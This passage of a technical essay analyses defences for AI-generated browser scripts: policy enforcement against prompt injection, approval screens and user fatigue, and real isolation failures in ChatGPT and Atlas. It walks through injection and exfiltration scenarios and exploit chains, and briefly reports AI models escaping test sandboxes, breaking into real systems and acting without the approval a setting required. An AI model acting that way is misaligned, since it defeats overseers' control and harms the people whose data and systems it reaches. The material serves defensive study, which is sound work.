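| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Shi and colleagues measured usefulness by how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. With GPT-4o, usefulness stayed about the same on both collections. With other models as the agent, they report either no loss or a "marginal reduction" without an attack, and more completed tasks under attack.

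The 1.0% comes from a setting that automatically approved every wider policy, which Shi and colleagues chose to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore contributed nothing to that figure, which is due almost entirely to the rules the model wrote. Refusing every wider policy lowered the rate further, and having a person review the first policy and every wider one lowered it to zero. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, so the reviewer would have had little to do.

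Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think even a person would struggle to spot them without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. Hand-written rules that included this knowledge stopped every attack.

The models in these tests are old by now, and newer ones resist far more attacks unaided. Policies may still help newer models, since they stopped over 90% of the attacks that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without them. A larger difference from the shop owner's case is that the tested agents chose their calls one at a time. Updating the policy after each call would require a model while the script runs, and the script was supposed to run without one. A generated script will usually need a fixed grant, so the 2.5% for the first policy is probably the closest comparison.

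*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for leaving the agent's written answers unprotected and for relying on its policies being correct and complete. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. Progent's solver can detect that a new policy is looser, but somebody still has to reject it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user who approves the wrong change can undo the protection.

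## The case for asking the user: approval screens

A broker can compare a call with the shop owner's grant, but the grant is based on a guess about what she wanted. Only she knows, for example, which of two totals on an order page belongs in her spreadsheet. The host can therefore stop before an important step and show an approval screen, a dialog where the user allows or refuses an action, a plan or a destination.

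Users often notice what they want only when an agent is about to do something else. In an example from *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste often didn't mention the brand until they saw the agent going against their preference. A grant based on the original request can't include a preference the user hasn't expressed yet.

Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending a list of home addresses to a stranger's server. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks the user only after such an action.

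Approval also makes it clearer who is responsible. The shop owner, not the model, answers for her customers' accounts. If she approves a refund, the decision is hers and the host has a record of it. But holding her responsible is fair only if she could understand the question and had a reasonable alternative to saying yes. A click on "Allow" is weak evidence of consent if the screen showed forty lines of code to someone who can't read code. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that AI agents require more than a human in the loop, and also discusses monitoring, steering and auditing.

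### What each kind of approval lets through

An approval can cover anything from a whole plan to one call. The broader it is, the more can happen later without another question.

| What the user approves | Example | What can happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | Copy names and totals from ten orders into "Orders 2026" | Steps that don't match the plan, unless the host enforces it |
| A site | Work on the shop's admin site | Anything her login allows there, including refunds and deletions |
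| A network destination | Contact an exchange-rate service | Sending that server any data the script holds |
| A single call | Add this name and this total as a row | Only that call |

A plan is easiest for the shop owner to judge because it describes the job as she thinks of it. However, a step like "copy the totals" looks the same whether the script reads the right total or the wrong one. The host also has to turn the approved plan into a grant, because otherwise nothing forces the script to follow the plan.

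*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent in a study of 48 people using live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies helped people much less with stopping a problematic action once it was visible. Plan approval therefore seems to work mainly by preventing problematic actions, and a host still needs some way to catch the ones that get past it.

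Approving a site or destination can also allow data to be sent to other people's accounts there. The upload from Anthropic's Cowork went to an attacker's account at an approved address. Asking the user to approve each call avoids this problem but interrupts them much more often.

### What a sound screen needs

The host must draw the approval screen where the script can't change it. A script in a sandboxed frame can draw a convincing copy inside its own frame, but a click on the copy gives the script no permission. A script injected into the shop's page is more dangerous, because it can cover or click a dialog that the extension puts in the same page. The extension should show the approval screen in its own window or side panel instead.

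The screen must also show the real target and arguments that the broker checked. The shop owner can compare "Add Maria Lopez, 48.20, to Orders 2026" with the order, but she learns very little from "Update spreadsheet?" The host should not rely on the model's summary, because text that an attacker can influence may make the dialog misdescribe the action.

Poor descriptions have contributed to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the screen showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a program called `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is inside run. A screen that shows only "Run this script?" also leaves out what the code will do.

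The approval must apply to the exact call shown on the screen. If the script changes the amount or the recipient, the broker has to show a new approval screen. An approval should also work only once, since permission to add a row does not cover adding it twice.

An approval request should expire too, because a user who returns from lunch and clicks "Allow" may be answering a question about a page that has since changed. Broader permissions need an end date or an obvious way to cancel them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Cowork, new sessions started without the old permissions, but a reopened session kept its access to a folder. The only permanent ways they found to revoke that access were the operating system's controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

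If the user closes the screen, ignores it or loses the connection, the host should refuse the call. The Enter key should not trigger "Allow", because the user may be typing when the screen appears. A user who refuses should still have a useful way to continue. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can return an action for a person to edit its details before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The shop owner could then correct one total without abandoning all ten rows.

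### Stopping at side effects in Chrome DevTools

A host can ask the user less often if it lets a script run until the script tries to change something. The AI assistance feature in Chrome's DevTools, a set of tools for web developers, works this way. Google's Gemini model writes JavaScript and runs it on the page the developer is inspecting, for example to find out why two boxes overlap.

*How we introduced Gemini to Chrome DevTools* (Rudenko and Erdogmus, 2025) explains how DevTools decides when to ask the developer about AI-generated code. V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, checks the code as it runs against a list of built-in functions known to have no side effects. Code that only measures page elements or reads styles runs without a question. If the check detects that the code is modifying the page, execution pauses so the developer can review the code and choose "Continue" or "Cancel" (Google,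 *Chat with AI assistance*).

This avoids having to predict what a program will do from its text. The engine only has to recognise a change when the script attempts one. If Google's engineers forget to list a harmless function, the only result is an unnecessary question.

The check doesn't protect privacy, because it looks for changes to the page and a script can read a page without changing it. In DevTools, Gemini receives the information its code collects, which is usually acceptable when a developer wants help with a page layout. On the shop's seventh order page, the same rule would let a script read the customer's home address without asking. DevTools can also show its users code because they are mostly programmers. The shop owner instead needs to see the name, the total and the spreadsheet.

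The feature first appeared in this form with Chrome 132 in January 2025. Google later decided to hand more of the work to separate coding agents, and *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 149)* announces that automated styling fixes will be deprecated with Chrome 152. The method would still work elsewhere, for example in a browser extension whose broker runs harmless reads at once and holds every write until the user answers.

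### How many screens for ten orders

The shop owner's script makes ten reads and ten writes. If the planted delivery note has also led the model to add a call that messages the data to a stranger, there are 21 calls. The number of screens depends on the host's rule:

| The host asks about | Screens for the ordinary task | Screens with the planted message |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 20 | 21 |
| Every write or message | 10 | 11 |
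| Only calls outside the grant | 0 | 1 |

Asking the user to approve every call would mix the dangerous call with twenty harmless ones that look much alike. If she runs the script five times a day, she will see at least 100 screens. Asking only about writes halves the number but still makes her approve ten nearly identical rows each run.

The last rule shows the one unusual call on its own approval screen. This works only if the grant is right, and she may need one more screen at the start to approve the grant. If the grant allowed every tool, no call would trigger a screen and the rule wouldn't protect her.

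### Studies of permissions and browser warnings

Approval screens existed long before AI agents, and people often ignored them. In 2012, Android showed users an app's permissions when they installed it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% paid attention to the permissions. Only 3% of the survey's respondents correctly answered all the questions about what permissions meant. Egelman (2012), a co-author, reports that 42% of the laboratory participants did not know the permissions existed.

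The Android evidence is weaker against a screen that asks about a specific action. Android users saw the permission list after they had decided to install the app, and it described what the app might do at some unknown time. Users can judge "Send these ten names to this server" more easily than "Read contacts".

Warnings about immediate danger did better. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to real users. People continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm that its connection to a site is secure.

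Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings. *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (WeLiveSecurity, 2013) quotes two possible explanations from the researchers: users might be ignoring valid warnings, or the browser might be annoying them with invalid ones. Chrome users clicked through malware warnings much less often, so they were not ignoring every warning. What a warning says and how often it is wrong probably have a large effect on whether people heed it.

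### How people supervise AI agents

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. 62% of users have either switched off permission checks at some time or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

The 97% approval rate shows that most prompts interrupt people for something they accept, but it doesn't show how many dangerous calls they miss. Suppose 1,000 prompts include ten dangerous calls. A perfect reviewer approves the other 990, a rate of 99%. Someone who refuses 30 harmless calls and approves all ten dangerous ones has a rate of 97%, and so looks more careful if judged by the rate alone. The high rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that people detect danger in them either, because a user may reject a safe plan for taking the wrong approach.

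To measure attention, researchers have to show people a known bad action. Anthropic did this when it compared paid testers with auto mode's classifier. Each of the 1,053 testers worked on a coding task, and partway through, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous prompts early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

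The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading after too many requests. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since testers also missed about 83% early on. The test environment was artificial, testers had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to support making auto mode the default. Someone protecting their own bank account might do better, but the miss rate is still high enough to take seriously.

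*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people more like the shop owner, none of whom worked in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as handling email and booking a trip. The task required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 went beyond it.

One group approved every action. In a second group, a model allowed routine actions and sent the rest to the user. The remaining participants chose in advance "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

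| | Every action | Model filters first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of screens | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

Users' own rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because users rarely made a firm decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions when the screens appeared. Participants in all three groups reported high control. Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that set its own rules. After statistical correction, that group differed reliably from the group that was asked every time, but not from the group with the filter.

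Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Of the people who saw every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might want. That supports the argument that only the user knows which actions are welcome. It is harder to explain why 35% let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet and 35% let it read private messages. Yan's simulation had no real consequences, so people may have been less careful than usual.

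Supervision can help in an actual browser. In the controlled study in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people supervised an agent on pages with dark patterns, meaning designs that manipulate users into choices such as accepting a hidden charge. Supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks. But they focused on the agent's path, noticed less of the rest of the page and found the work more tiring. They sometimes avoided a trick without realising it was there.

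People may also check carefully and still miss the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 participants who inspected an agent's code and ran tests, but never produced the evidence that would have revealed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks even though their success at finding defects varied widely. A visible failure made some of them look more closely, but not always for long. If the shop owner checked only that ten rows appeared, they would not notice that the script had copied the wrong total into each one.

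### Fewer screens, filters and undo

Anthropic's results suggest that asking users less often and at a better time would help somewhat, because its testers caught more dangerous commands early in a session. But if people catch only about 17% of them even before they have seen many prompts, asking less often won't make approval screens reliable unless the content of the screens also improves.

The host could combine the shop owner's ten writes into one question. The broker would let the script read the orders but would hold the new rows. It would then show her a table of all ten names and totals next to the name of the spreadsheet, and she could compare a few with the open tabs before saying yes. This works because the script doesn't need the result of one write to prepare the next. If later steps depended on earlier writes, the task would need more than one screen or a temporary copy of the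 spreadsheet.

Another response is to let a classifier handle routine requests, as auto mode does. In Anthropic's comparison of sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so their tasks may have differed. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic said it would make an automated check, rather than a question about each action, the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans.

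A good filter still leaves the final decision to the user in difficult cases. In Yan's study, the model removed eight harmless questions and correctly sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. The filtering did not make people refuse more.

Users also need to know when a model is deciding for them. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. It said that it had inferred permission from the prompt. The only way they found to prevent this was to remove Claude's access to the tool. The inference may have been correct, but "Needs approval" should mean that a person approves the action.

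Undo is the most attractive alternative for ordinary changes. Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel an action, or a way to reverse it afterwards. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where possible. DevTools records Gemini's style changes in a panel where the developer can roll them back. The shop owner's extension could keep a list of the rows it added so that the owner can remove them with one click.

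Undo lets people judge a result after seeing it, rather than having to imagine it from an approval request. But it can't recall data that has already been sent out, and it works only if someone notices the mistake in time. If the shop owner finds the wrong totals a month later, she may already have used them in her accounts.

The broker should therefore refuse some calls outright, without showing a countdown or an approval screen. Auto mode now has a category of actions that its classifier is never meant to approve, including sending private data outside. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or do it themselves. The message to a stranger in the shop owner's script belongs in the same category. If the broker refuses it, protecting her customers' names doesn't depend on her reading the twenty-first screen.

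## Where isolation has failed: the browser or the application around it

The broker can refuse the message to a stranger only if the script cannot bypass the broker. In the shop owner's extension, the browser must therefore keep the script in its frame, away from the extension's own code, her logins and the "Allow" button. The other sandbox designs also depend on the browser. QuickJS, for example, stays isolated only if the browser's WebAssembly works properly.

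Kinlan trusts browsers because their makers have had about thirty years of practice with hostile code. Yet between October 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI had to fix three serious failures in products built on browser technology. These failures don't necessarily contradict Kinlan's reasoning, because isolation also depends on people other than browser makers. Browser makers write the engine, which runs the code and enforces rules such as the same-origin policy. The host's developers choose the sandbox's settings, including the frame's permissions and the CSP. They also write or import the rest of the host's code, which receives messages from the sandbox and holds the privileges.

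A flaw in the browser engine can endanger every site the user visits, and only the browser maker can fix it. A bad setting or a carelessly written message handler usually endangers one product, and can do so even when the browser works as designed.

### A keyboard in ChatGPT's main page

On 18 October 2026, the security company Parameter reported to OpenAI that a shared ChatGPT conversation could take over the account of a signed-in user who opened it. Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, explains that the attack began with a script that ChatGPT had generated, running in one of its HTML previews.

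The frame did isolate the preview. ChatGPT ran it under a separate web address, so the browser stopped its code from reading the main page. But ChatGPT had also loaded a library called MathLive into the main page for an interactive graph in the conversation. MathLive's on-screen keyboard for typing formulas accepted messages from other windows without checking where they came from. One type of message could change the keyboard's layout, and MathLive inserted the new layout into ChatGPT's page as HTML.

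Two more protections should have stopped the attack here. MathLive passed the layout through a function that appeared to remove dangerous HTML but only marked the text as safe. ChatGPT's CSP blocked scripts written directly into the page but allowed scripts from a handful of outside domains, including YouTube. The attacker could make a YouTube service return code of their choosing, which then ran with ChatGPT's own origin.

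Parameter confirmed that the code could list the victim's conversations, read a private one and send its contents to an outside server. It could also act on the account as the user. The first version of the attack worked only if the victim had connected an app that the researchers controlled. In the final version, the victim only had to open the link, and Parameter reproduced this three times in a separate account.

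Infobae reports that OpenAI raised the report to its P1 severity class on 21 October and had blocked the attack in ChatGPT's web versions by 26 October. It paid Parameter $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, calls "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw. Parameter published its account on 28 October. Three days later, MathLive released a version whose keyboard accepts messages only from its own origin unless a developer allows others.

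Parameter says it found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real users. But it tested only accounts under its own control and could not search OpenAI's logs, so this is weak evidence that no one did.

The attack needed several mistakes in a row, and a correct check at any step would have stopped it. None of the mistakes was in the browser engine. The sandboxed frame worked as the HTML standard specifies, but the standard also allows frames to send messages, and a component in the main page trusted them.

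A better broker would not have prevented this attack, because the keyboard listened for messages separately. Even if the host had given the preview a private connection and checked every request on it, the attack would still have skipped the check, in Anderson's terms. A host's developers therefore have to examine every library they load into the privileged page, including those that seem unrelated to the sandbox. They can make this easier by keeping that page small and putting components such as graphs in a separate frame.

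The CSP had the same weakness as Cowork's list of approved addresses. ChatGPT needed YouTube for some of its features, but its policy also allowed a service that nobody had intended to use as a source of scripts.

The same mistake could be worse in the shop owner's extension. If its side panel used a charting library with a similar listener, a script in the frame could put HTML into a page that has access to her tabs and keys. Chrome's default policy for extension pages restricts outside scripts more than ChatGPT's did, so the attacker might only be able to change what the panel displays, but that could be enough to falsify an approval screen.

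### Pop-ups that left the sandbox

A month earlier, OpenAI had fixed another flaw in the same previews, which affected Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes this as an optional setting that limits the connections through which a prompt injection could send data out. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that a preview could still open a window with none of those limits.

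The cause was two frame permissions, `allow-popups` and another that lets the new windows run outside the sandbox. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that ChatGPT intercepted the preview page's attempts to open a window. But a frame nested inside the preview had its own copy of the browser function that opens windows, and ChatGPT had not modified that copy.

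ChatGPT's check was therefore inside the sandbox, where a script could bypass it, as in SandboxJS. On 18 September 2026, OpenAI removed both permissions, according to Clubic, and Check Point confirmed that its method no longer worked. The browser itself now blocks the window, whichever frame tries to open it.

An attacker could have used the flaw by getting someone to chat with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share. The pop-up could send the user's messages to the attacker's server. It could also show a fake ChatGPT update with a link to malware, though the user still had to click the link to download it. If the user was signed out, the attacker could redirect the main window to a fake login page.

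How much the user had to do depended on the program around the preview. In a browser, the user had to open the preview first, according to iXBT's *Личные данные пользователей ChatGPT могли утекать даже без их участия*. ChatGPT Classic, OpenAI's older desktop app, opened the preview without a click, so chatting with the attacker's GPT was enough. Clubic attributes this to how the app was built with Electron, a tool that turns a website into a desktop program. A host that tests its sandbox only in Chrome would miss this difference.

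The harm was serious but narrower than in Parameter's case. TechRadar's article describes no way for the pop-up to read old conversations, although its headline says the researchers gained access to a user's "entire chat history". According to the article, the sandbox kept the preview's code away from ChatGPT's cookies and stored data. Data could get out of the sandbox, but the barrier that stops a script from reading the host's data appears to have held.

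A scanner could find this kind of mistake more easily than a flaw in a message handler, because the host lists a frame's permissions by name in one place. A developer could add an automatic test that rejects any release that gives a generated script's frame a permission outside an agreed list. The test would have flagged both pop-up permissions, unless whoever wrote the list had included them on purpose.

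Running the code on a server does not prevent configuration problems. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a leak from the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code on OpenAI's servers. One malicious prompt in an ordinary conversation could cause messages and uploaded files to be sent out through DNS lookups.

### Too many trusted sites in Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's Chromium-based browser, with an agent that can work in the user's tabs. On 23 October 2025, Hacktron, a company that sells AI agents for finding security flaws, reported a problem in it. OpenAI had given privileged functions to too many of its own websites, so an attacker did not have to escape from a sandbox.

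Chromium's processes communicate through a system called Mojo. Chrome normally lets only its own internal pages, such as settings and downloads, use the powerful functions available through Mojo. In Atlas, every site under chatgpt.com and openai.com could use some of these functions, because the agent's chat page needed to control the browser. A flaw in any of those sites could therefore let an attacker use the same functions.

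Hacktron found such a flaw on OpenAI's forum, where the page's code used an address from an incoming message without checking it. If someone visited the attacker's page, the attacker's code could open and close their tabs and read the address of every page they visited as it loaded.

An attacker who can read page addresses can sometimes take over an account. Many sites use a system called OAuth to let people sign in with an account they hold elsewhere, and OAuth often passes a temporary code in a page's address. In its demonstration, Hacktron captured one of these codes for GitHub, a service where programmers store their work, and used it to reach the victim's files there.

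OpenAI fixed Atlas on the day of the report and later paid $5,000. Hacktron had earlier found a similar weakness in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, where an extension accepted commands from any site under perplexity.com.

The engine's own same-origin check did not fail in Atlas. OpenAI had added a function that reports the addresses of all tabs, and the forum was on the list of sites allowed to call it. Hacktron describes the flaw as "effectively breaking the same-origin policy", which is fair as a description of the result, since one site learned what the user was doing on others. Hacktron also tried, without success, to run code inside other sites' pages and to find a way to run programs on the computer.

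Atlas shows that "trust the browser" needs a more precise meaning when the browser contains an agent. Chromium's old rules may be as strong as ever in such a product, but the agent needs new functions that cross the boundaries those rules set. The same problem applies on a smaller scale to the shop owner's extension. If it takes commands from its maker's website, it should accept them only from the page that needs to send them, not from the whole domain. It should also leave out any function that lists all her tabs, because her ten orders don't require it.

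### How many engine flaws an escape needs

None of these attacks needed a flaw in the browser engine. Google has repeatedly had to fix such flaws in Chrome that attackers were already using, but an attacker usually needs more than one to break out through the engine.

The first flaw has to be in the code that handles web pages, such as the part that compiles JavaScript. It lets the script take control of the process it runs in and bypass the browser's rules there. The operating system still limits what that process may do. To read files or start programs, the attacker needs a second flaw, in the browser's main process or in the operating system. Both flaws have to work on the same computer at the same time, so an update that removes either one stops the attack.

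The number of severe engine flaws is a poor guide to the number of sandbox escapes. A flaw can be rated severe because it gives an attacker control of one page's process, even if the attacker can't get out of that process. Many flaws crash the browser but never become a working attack.

However, an attacker may not need to reach the whole computer. The shop owner's valuable data is in the extension and her open tabs, so the number of flaws depends on which pages share a process with the script:

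| Where the host runs the script | Engine flaws needed to reach the host page's data |
|---|---|
| Desktop Chrome, frame with an opaque origin | Usually two |
| Desktop Firefox, same frame | One, because the frame shares the host's process |
| Chrome extension, sandboxed frame not listed in the manifest | One, because it shares the extension's process |
| Desktop Chrome, MCP Apps proxy on a subdomain of the host's own site | Often one, because both count as the same site |

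These numbers follow from how each browser assigns processes, and they apply only if the host's settings and message handlers are sound. Even then they are only typical, because one flaw in the browser's main process might be enough if a script could trigger it directly, and a Spectre attack reads memory without taking control of anything.

A host can't repair the browser's engine, but it can choose a setup that takes two flaws to escape and reduce the script's contact with the engine. If the script runs in QuickJS compiled to WebAssembly, the browser never compiles the script's own JavaScript. An attacker would first have to break QuickJS or find a flaw in the browser's engine that can be triggered through the few operations QuickJS performs. Placing QuickJS inside a sandboxed frame adds another barrier but somewhat reduces speed.

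Flaws in the host's code are easier to look for. A website sends its JavaScript to every visitor, so researchers can read it without special access. Hacktron's team found the forum flaw by hand in a few days, after their automated tool failed to find anything quickly. Parameter had to link more mistakes than a typical engine attack requires, but each was an ordinary programming error that a web developer could understand.

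### The failures by layer

| Case | What failed | What an attacker could do | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre, 2018 | Engine and processor: pages from different sites shared a process | Read other sites' data from memory | Chrome gave sites separate processes |
| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode, repaired September 2026 | Settings: two pop-up permissions. The desktop app also opened windows without a click | Send out messages, show false login pages | OpenAI removed both permissions |
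| ChatGPT shared links, repaired October 2026 | Host's code: a library trusted messages from any frame. The CSP also allowed too much | Read private chats and act as the user | OpenAI blocked the attack; MathLive changed its default |
| ChatGPT Atlas, repaired October 2025 | Host's code: too many sites could call privileged functions | Control tabs and capture login codes | OpenAI released a corrected version the same day |

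The layers overlap in practice. Parameter's attack began with the host's code, but a tighter CSP setting would have stopped it. In Atlas, OpenAI wrote both the browser and the application, so it makes little sense to blame only one. It is more useful to distinguish failures by who could have prevented them. OpenAI could have prevented all three recent failures without any change to Chromium or web standards.

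This supports Kinlan's view of browsers, but it doesn't make his conclusion safe for every host. He is right that a small team should not write its own isolation when browser makers have already built it. The team still has to write the settings and message handlers, and OpenAI got these wrong despite having far more money and security staff than a typical extension maker.

Repairs to the browser and to a library also spread differently. Once Google fixes an engine flaw, Chrome updates itself on most computers, which protects users on every site they visit. MathLive's fix protects a site only after the site's developers install the new version. Parameter's account was public for three days before the library's default became safe, so other sites that used the keyboard next to untrusted frames may have been exposed.

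### Whether a more skilled author changes the estimate

A sandbox that holds against a careless model might fail against one that is very good at finding flaws. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which is above High on the company's own scale. The rating makes it unwise to assume that only a few human experts can find and combine engine flaws, although it does not show that Astra can escape from a browser.

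The chance that a script escapes is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. As an invented example, suppose one generated script in a million tries to escape and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. A billion scripts would then lead to about one escape. If more skilled authors raised the success rate to one in ten, there would be about a hundred escapes, even though nearly all scripts were still harmless. The rarity of attempts is therefore little reassurance once many authors have the skill to succeed.

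A host can't protect itself by choosing a less capable model, because the model that writes the script may not need the skill to devise the attack. An attacker can prepare the difficult part in advance, with any available model or human help, and then plant it in a page for the user's model to copy. Parameter worked roughly this way. Its researchers found the flaws, and the preview in the shared conversation only had to send two messages.

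Exploiting flaws in settings and host code may take less skill than people think. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox during a cybersecurity test and then into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, thought that an openly available model from 2025 could have done the same with suitable tools. "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes," he wrote. This was his opinion, not a test result, and the sandbox was a container on a server, which has different weak points from a browser frame.

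Part of that incident supports him. The agent used sandboxes belonging to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. According to Modal's technical chief, the customer had left them open, so anyone on the internet could run code in them, and Modal's isolation was never broken. Modal has an obvious interest in saying so, but if the account is right, the agent didn't need skill at escaping for this step.

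The incident led Anthropic to check its own tests, where it found three similar cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Claude used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, and the test's operators believed this, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, nobody had blocked the access.

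More skilled models should therefore raise the estimated risk most for the engine. Ordinary researchers could already exploit settings and message handlers, but engine attacks have been too difficult for most people. If models make these attacks easy, a host that runs the script in its own process will lose much of its protection, and it will matter more whether an attacker needs one flaw or two.

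Defenders can use the same skill. Browser makers can search their code with these models before attackers do, and a host can have one review its message handlers, as Willison did with Datasette Apps. Defenders have the source code and can repair many flaws at once, but an attacker needs only one working exploit chain on a computer that hasn't been updated. It is hard to say who gains more overall, but a large browser team is better placed to keep up than someone who maintains an extension alone.

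### What the published cases can't show

Three recent failures were in settings and host code and none were in the engine, but that doesn't establish how much safer the engine is. As with the sandbox libraries, the count depends on where researchers look. Researchers rarely publish searches that find nothing, and attackers who find a flaw have good reason to keep it secret.

All three cases also involve OpenAI. The company's enormous number of users and its reward programme attract researchers, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that its developers are careless.

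Rewards influence who looks for flaws. Hacktron mentions a researcher who earned $44,625 for an attack that took over Facebook accounts, about nine times what OpenAI paid for either the Atlas flaw or Parameter's. People who can find such flaws may go where the pay is better, and some buyers do not want the flaws repaired.

Hacktron found overly broad lists of trusted sites in both of the AI browsers it had examined, and it expects to find the same problem in others. But even if Hacktron had picked the two browsers at random, which it did not, the result would be compatible with as few as about 22% of AI browsers having the problem.

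Estimating how often isolation fails requires knowing how many runs went well, and Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests is unusual in giving such a number. It covered 141,006 runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents. That rate can't be applied to browser scripts, because the models in those runs had been told to attack something, and the failure was an open network connection that most of the runs may not have had. No comparable figure is public for HTML previews, although the companies that run them could count both the previews and the confirmed breaches.

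Such counts from several hosts, divided by layer, would do much to settle the dispute. They would leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so a controlled test would also be needed. Independent testers could build one host page containing a secret and run scripts there in several arrangements: a frame in the host's process, a frame in its own process, and QuickJS inside a frame. They would give human experts and the strongest available models the same time and money to extract the secret, and publish both failed and successful attempts.

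If the successful attacks came almost entirely through message handlers and permissions, even with the strongest models, hosts should focus on smaller pages and stricter settings. If attacks often succeeded through an updated browser engine, that would be a stronger argument against running generated scripts on the same computer as valuable logins at all. The testers would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, because a sandbox that withstood older models might not withstand newer ones.

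## Whether a script that needs a live, logged-in page can be confined

A script that has to work in the page itself can't do its job from inside a perfectly sealed frame. To show a running total beside the shop owner's order list, for example, the code has to read and change a live page, meaning one open in her own browser session with its logins and data. Code that runs there acts with the site's authority.

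So far, the instruction planted in the delivery note has been to send data to a stranger's server. Suppose the instruction is instead to send the other nine customers' addresses to the seventh customer, through the shop's own customer messaging form. The script never leaves the permitted site, and the shop's server receives what looks like an ordinary message from the owner. A defence that only checks traffic between sites will not detect this.

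### What a frame and an isolated world leave open

A script in a sandboxed frame has an opaque origin, so it can't read or change any page the user has open. The host would have to do any reading or changing for it.

The extension can instead inject the script into the page, where Chrome's isolated world separates only the script's variables from the page's. *Extension foundations*, a guide for extension developers, warns that "isolation is not a trust boundary", because the script and the page's own code share the same document. The shop owner's script could therefore read the addresses, fill in the message form and press the button.

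Chrome's userScripts interface lets an extension run code that is not in its package. The extension can run a script in the main world, where it shares the page's JavaScript environment, including its variables, instead of in the separate user-script world (Chromium, 2023).

Google has since added features that suit generated scripts. In *PSA*, Dunk (2025) announced support for several user-script worlds, so two scripts no longer have to share variables. He also announced `execute`, a function that injects a script when the user does something. Previously, extensions had to register every script in advance. In Chromium, a script can't send messages to the extension unless the developer enables them.

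These settings mainly protect the extension, though a strict CSP for the script's world may also block some direct requests to a stranger's server. None of them limits what the script does to the document, so it can still use the shop's message form, which works without the extension.

The user's only control over the interface is each extension's "Allow User Scripts" switch. One reason for separating it from developer mode, according to Lulejian, is that many companies keep developer mode off on their computers, which would prevent their staff from using extensions that rely on the interface. According to Tampermonkey, a popular user script manager, the userScripts permission on its own triggers no warning at installation. The switch is therefore the user's main chance to refuse, and it has no setting for what a script may do on a page.

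### Page access or narrow operations

Some developers accept that the script will have access to the whole page. They rely on the model to write only what the user asked for, on a list of sites where the script may run, and on the user's approval. Their best argument is that the browser's ordinary document functions work on every website, even though each site is built differently.

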